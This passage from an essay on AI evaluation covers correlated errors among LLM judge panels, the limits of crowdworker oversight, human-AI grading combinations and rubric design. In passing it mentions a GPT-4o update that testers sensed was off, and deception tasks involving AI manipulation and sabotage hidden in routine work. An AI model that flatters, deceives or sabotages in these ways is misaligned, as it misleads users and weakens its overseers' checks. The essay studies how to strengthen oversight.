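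Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, that comes to 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

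The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates should have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so their agreement wasn't a safe reason to skip a human check.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined judges from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, found more benefit from variety. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were still worth only about 2.6 independent ones, although the panel beat every individual judge.

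A different design doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how three LLM judges had graded the 84 items that a decision model called Jev got wrong with the most confidence. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%.

Some of these "errors" may be errors in the human labels. On the tests with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed. A similar problem affects Kohli's estimate that a panel of ten people is worth four to six independent raters, about twice as many as the LLM panel. The study treated the majority human answer as correct, so a mistake shared by most people would be scored as correct, and models that avoided it would be marked wrong.

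Models do make many of the same errors, though the overlap is hard to measure exactly. It results from how companies currently build models, so someone may yet train a judge that makes different errors. So far, however, more accurate models have overlapped more.

### Checking work beyond the rater's ability

People are useful as a second opinion only if they catch some of the judge's mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 420 crowdworkers and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The questions covered specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. On the main test set, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, while the crowdworkers' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

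People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. Someone who always knew whom to believe could have reached about 78% accuracy. Xu and colleagues had to rely on how confident the people and the model were, and their best combination reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. On deception, the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

So the objection that people can't check work beyond their competence is correct when raters are used to find mistakes. Experts would do better than these crowdworkers, but stronger models than GPT-5-mini would also leave them fewer mistakes to catch. The objection doesn't apply when people's own reactions set the standard, because a patient who can't tell whether medical advice is sound can still say that it was frightening to read.

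People and the model made different kinds of mistakes. On deception, people noticed manipulation and everyday signs of fraud, while the model noticed technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. But people outscored the model on only one of the three deception tests, and only by one item out of 60.

### Grading with AI help

Jain and colleagues had more success at combining human and AI judgments, on a narrower task. Crowdworkers and an AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker searched the web, judged each sentence up to 50 times and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict.

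The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of showing people the AI's work on uncertain sentences. The only one that clearly helped was showing the search results and quotations from web pages without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

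| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

The combined accuracy reached 91.3% with the quotations and enough raters for a majority vote. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, raters working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. In that round, the quotations made no clear difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues also chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the benefit might be smaller on new sentences.

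Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

The answers in these studies could at least be checked against facts, but on subjective questions, AI help can change the standard itself. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, GPT-4's suggestions pulled people's labels towards the model's and also changed what a set of conversations about vaccine decisions seemed to be about. By majority vote, people working alone applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotations, while people who saw the suggestions applied it to 19.

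A developer can therefore give raters evidence when they check facts, but should not show them a model's opinions when asking what they think of an answer's tone.

### Problems nobody put in the rubric

OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, though no test checked for it. Shankar and colleagues found that people revise their criteria as they read and, according to *RubricCraft* (2026), that some criteria make sense only in relation to the answers people have seen. For example, people can object to yet another Emily only after seeing the earlier ones. A standard written in advance will always miss some problems like these.

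Automatic methods can also miss the important question. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break difficult items into smaller questions for people to answer. This helped with factual and reading tasks, but not with deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model wrote questions about the gardening advice, but none about whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously.

That weakness may be temporary, since a better model or prompt could overcome it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that criteria generated automatically during training went beyond the rubrics people had written. Some of the new criteria covered evidence or practical feasibility. Another was to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", much as a person might object to needless lists. Models can also read far more answers than any tester, so they may well become better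 than people at spotting new patterns.

Deciding which patterns matter is another question. Huang and colleagues also let a model propose new criteria for emotional support, and kept a change only if it raised this score:

fitness = discrimination × reliability × transfer × orthogonality

The formula gives a set of criteria a high score if it separates the models, gives stable scores, works on new topics and doesn't measure the same thing twice. The process added four criteria and then stopped automatically. But the formula doesn't measure whether anyone cares about a criterion. Counting semicolons might do well on all four terms, and the developer would still have to ask users whether heavy use of semicolons irritates them or whether they even notice it.
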